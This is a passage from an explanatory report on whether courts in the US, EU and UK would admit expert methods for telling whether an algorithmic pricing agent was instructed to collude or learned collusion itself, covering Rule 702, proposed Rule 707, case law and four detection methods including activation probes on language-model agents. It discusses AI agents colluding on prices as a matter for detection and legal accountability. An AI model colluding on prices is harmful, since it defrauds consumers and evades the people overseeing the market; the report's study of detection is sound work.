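If a firm commissions reruns to reduce its damages, a US federal judge must first decide whether its expert may present the method to a jury. If the judge allows it, the jury decides how much weight to give it.

A reliable test can still provide weak evidence. Suppose an expert has shown on thousands of agents that some pattern is 1.4 times as likely when a person wrote the pricing rule as when the algorithm learned it. Finding that pattern would raise an even chance that a person wrote the rule to only 58%. A judge could well admit this evidence, because evidence is relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable. If another expert claims a ratio of 50 but can't show where the number comes from, the judge may exclude that testimony.

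### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

A message such as GB eye's email needs no expert. The side offering it mainly has to show that it is genuine. Expert opinions have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whose current text, amended in 2023, appears in Trial Magazine (2025). The side offering the expert must show the judge that four things are "more likely than not" true:

- The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
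- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, explains that the more-likely-than-not standard already applied before 2023. The amendment wrote it into the rule because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury. The requirement applies to both sides, so a firm with nothing to prove at trial must still show that its expert's method is reliable before the expert can testify that the agent learned to collude.

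In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested five factors for judging whether an expert's method is reliable: whether anyone has tested it, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. A method can pass without satisfying all of these Daubert factors.

Expert evidence must also fit the question in dispute. In the court's example, the phase of the moon can help show whether a night was dark but not, without further proof, whether somebody behaved irrationally that night. Researchers built most of the methods in this field to tell collusion from competition. An expert who uses one to tell instructed collusion from discovered collusion needs to know how often it mistakes discovered collusion for instructed collusion, and how often it does the reverse. Measuring these error rates requires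 testing the method on some agents known to have been instructed to collude and others known to have discovered collusion on their own.

Experts should also avoid overstating their conclusions. In its 2023 note, quoted by JD Supra, the committee says forensic experts should avoid claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" if their method is subjective. A likelihood ratio with its margin of error would be easier to defend than a flat statement that somebody told the agent to collude.

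### Proposed Rule 707

Some of these methods use AI themselves. A probe is a trained classifier, and several research teams have had a language model judge what another model wrote. Rule 702 already applies to expert testimony that relies on such a tool. The proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. The advisory committee published a first version in August 2025, received mixed comments, and rewrote the rule in May 2026 without sending it forward. In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary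 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project. Even if they revive it, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026).

The redraft would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to "a product of artificial intelligence" if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof.

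The redraft defines AI broadly enough to include a pricing agent. But the rule would probably not apply to a log showing that the agent charged 1.78 on a certain day, because the log is a record of what happened, not an opinion. The rule would apply to a printout in which a probe classified the agent as having been told to collude, if a party offered the printout without an expert. Such attempts may be rare, since a witness whose testimony appears in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched for cases in which a party had tried to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert and had found none by January 2026.

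The committee's draft note may matter more than the rule, because a judge could ask the note's questions under Rule 702. They include whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether an auditor can reproduce the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. An expert could prevent that by explaining how the system was trained and showing, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

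### Two rulings on computer methods

In *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* (2006), a company held a patent on a way of stirring tanks of slurry so that the liquid followed a roughly spiral path. Its expert used a computer simulation to show that the liquid in a competitor's tanks moved the same way. The competitor objected that he had used the wrong parameters. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that this objection affected how much weight the simulation deserved, not whether the jury could hear about it.

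Judges may be stricter now. JD Supra's *New Amendment Reiterates and Reinforces the Existing Standard for Admissibility* cites the ruling as an example of courts misapplying Rule 702. In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), the same appeals court ordered a new trial on a $20 million damages award over smart thermostats. The plaintiff's expert had testified that earlier licensees agreed to a particular royalty rate, but the licences did not support that. An expert who retrains a pricing agent in a market with a guessed demand formula could face a similar objection.

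*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) shows how much testing can support a computer method. Police found a pistol in the house of a man whose criminal record barred him from having one. The pistol carried DNA from three people, and he could have contributed only about 7% of it. A program called STRmix calculated that the DNA evidence was 49 million times as likely if he was one of the three as if he was not. The trial judge excluded this result, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. Researchers had tested STRmix on DNA mixtures from known contributors. In one published test, they compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people who had not contributed. In about 1% of these comparisons, the program's result wrongly suggested that the person had contributed.

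An expert on pricing agents would like to present the same kind of number, but nobody has done comparable testing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared 2,048 trained agents with only two hand-written rules.

### Europe and the UK

EU competition cases have no equivalent of a Daubert hearing. Judges evaluate evidence freely, according to its credibility. In *Dalmine* (2007), a steel tube maker that the European Commission had fined for joining a cartel objected to a document from an anonymous source. The Court of Justice held that the anonymity could affect the document's credibility but did not make it inadmissible.

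The Commission could therefore use a strategy graph in a decision without first proving its error rate. If the firm appealed, the judges could raise the same doubts when deciding what the graph proved. They could also appoint their own experts, as the Court of Justice did in *Wood Pulp* to study the producers' parallel prices. The experts thought the normal working of the market explained the prices better than collusion did, and the court annulled the finding that the producers had coordinated the prices they announced. National courts generally apply their own national rules of evidence.

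In England, a civil court can limit expert evidence to what it reasonably needs, and an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. The UK Supreme Court held in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016) that expert evidence must be supported by a reliable body of knowledge. Many competition claims go to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, where a panel of three decides without a jury. The panel can give a doubtful method little weight, so there is less reason to exclude it. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) covers recommendations that touch on expert evidence, but they concern using AI to prepare court documents, not the reliability of an expert's method.

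English criminal courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption helped the Post Office convict hundreds of branch managers using figures from Horizon, its faulty accounting system. In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. In a cartel prosecution, it might help show that a log of an agent's prices is accurate, but not why the agent charged those prices.

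### Forced price cuts and new partners

Forced-deviation tests have the strongest record of peer review. Calvano and colleagues published theirs in a leading economics journal, and several teams have reproduced the result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also released their code, random seeds and trained tables, so an opposing expert could repeat every step. Economists broadly accept that the test shows how an agent responds to a price cut, but they disagree about what the response means.

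A cross-examiner could ask whether a rule written by a programmer would have produced the same chart, and the expert would have to say yes. The expert's best reply would be to cite the rematching test, where learned collusion usually collapsed with an unfamiliar partner. But the cross-examiner could then ask how often hand-written rules collapse, and nobody has measured that.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso nearly ran the right experiment. They played every trained agent against nine scripted opponents, and the average collusion index was between 0.12 and 0.22 against each opponent. Playing a large set of hand-written rules against the same nine opponents would begin to supply the missing half of the error rate.

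The firm's lawyer could also point out that the firm's agent is a neural network, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claims to Q-learning tables in one simulated market. They think forced price changes and rematching would also work on neural networks, but they don't think their argument that prices must eventually repeat would apply. An expert could therefore use their procedure but would have to measure new percentages on agents like the firm's.

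### Strategy graphs

Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe their August 2026 paper as a preliminary draft. Conjeaud and colleagues draw a similar graph, which they call a response graph, and *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks (2025)* uses one that also includes the state of demand. These precedents help show that such a graph is an accepted way to describe a policy, but they do not validate counts of bottlenecks and direct routes as a test for collusion.

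Opposing counsel could start with the paper's own caveat that the screen is not a finding of collusion and cannot identify agreement or intent. Bottlenecks also account for only about 45% of the variation in the collusion index among the trained pairs (a correlation of 0.67).

A worse problem is that the method misses permanent punishment, one of the few signs that the collusion came from a programmer rather than from training. Its counts cover only the largest connected part of the graph, so the 27 equilibria with a grim trigger look competitive.

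The expert could reply that an investigator can examine the smaller parts of the graph too. A judge would probably admit the graph as a map of what the program charges in each state, as long as both sides agreed that it came from the right version of the program. It would be much harder to persuade a judge to admit an opinion that the graph shows an instruction.

### Activation probes

Probes are the only one of the four methods with published false-alarm rates. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probes on 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, but those rates are for innocent agents, not for agents that discovered collusion.

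Mohsin and Rahman explain why an expert can't just reinterpret the existing numbers. The expert can credit a probe's success to one cause only if the two groups differ solely in that cause and in what the agents write as a result. Ordinary colluders and honest agents differ in at least the instruction they received, the goal they hold and the decision they made.

The expert would probably also be asked how many methods they tried. Rose and colleagues found that no single way of combining the agents' scores was best across all tasks. If an expert tries five, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and reports whichever one raises an alarm, the real false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

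Rewording the prompts alone broke the false-alarm guarantee in Mohsin and Rahman's experiments, and a pricing prompt looks nothing like their committee instructions. The expert could answer that Mohsin and Rahman also found a way to restore the guarantee. If there are innocent sellers that run on the same language model, the expert could use them to set a new cut-off.

General acceptance would be hard to show for a method this new. When Mohsin and Rahman searched the literature in October 2026, they found no earlier test of whether probes for groups of agents detect the instruction or the decision. A judge might also worry that jurors would think a probe can read minds, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

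### Counterfactual retraining

Retraining would look the most familiar to a judge because it resembles the but-for models in damages cases and the simulation in *Liquid Dynamics*. The expert can report how often the algorithm colluded when retrained without instructions to do so, and can give a margin of error, but that margin covers only chance differences between runs. Nobody knows how often an expert who rebuilds a market would reach the wrong conclusion about a real agent.

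A good cross-examiner would ask what happens when one setting changes. If the expert's agents chose from 15 prices, the lawyer could ask about 100, knowing that agents with longer price lists colluded much less. The expert has a good reply if the choice of 15 came from the firm's own logs, but if it came from a textbook, the judge might decide that the opinion lacks sufficient facts or data.

If an expert can reproduce the released table exactly from the firm's records, they can show without statistics that the recorded training could have produced it. A jury could follow that demonstration without understanding Q-learning.

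| Method | Testing | Peer review and acceptance | Standards | Error rate for "instructed or discovered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-deviation and rematching tests | Thousands of trained agents, but few hand-written rules | Published and reproduced, though economists dispute what the results mean | No agreed set of starting prices or partners | None. Researchers have measured how trained agents behave, but not a comparable sample of instructed ones. |
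| Strategy graphs | 101 calculated equilibria and 2,400 trained pairs | Preliminary draft, though other researchers draw similar graphs | No cut-off for collusion | None |
| Activation probes | Nearly 4,000 committee and code-review episodes in the largest test, none about pricing | Very new | A proposed checklist of controls, but cut-offs do not carry over reliably | None. The published false-alarm rates are for innocent agents. |
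| Counterfactual retraining | Many simulated markets, but no firm's actual system | Common in economics, and similar to damages models | Depends on how much the firm recorded | None. Reruns give a collusion rate for one simulated market. |

### What would raise a method's standing

An expert could file the test, its settings and its cut-off with the court before seeing any results. This would answer the suspicion that the expert tried several methods and kept the most useful one. In their research, Mohsin and Rahman similarly registered their test of trained-in goals in advance.

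Measuring the missing error rates requires a blind test on agents known either to have been instructed to collude or to have learned it on their own. The instructed agents should include some with hand-written rules and others instructed through their reward, training examples or prompt. To show an error rate below 1% for each group, a method would have to classify about 300 instructed agents and about 300 that learned to collude without making a mistake.

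A neutral expert could reduce the arguments over settings. A federal judge can appoint one under Rule 706, though judges rarely do, and an English civil court can order the two sides to share an expert. The expert could run both sides' tests on the same frozen policy and report every result.

Both sides also need access to the program. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to let a murder defendant's expert examine the source code of TrueAllele, another program for analysing DNA mixtures, under a protective order. A pricing firm would probably object that its algorithm is a trade secret, and a judge could likewise order access under a protective order. If the algorithm uses a language model, the expert may also need the model supplier's cooperation.
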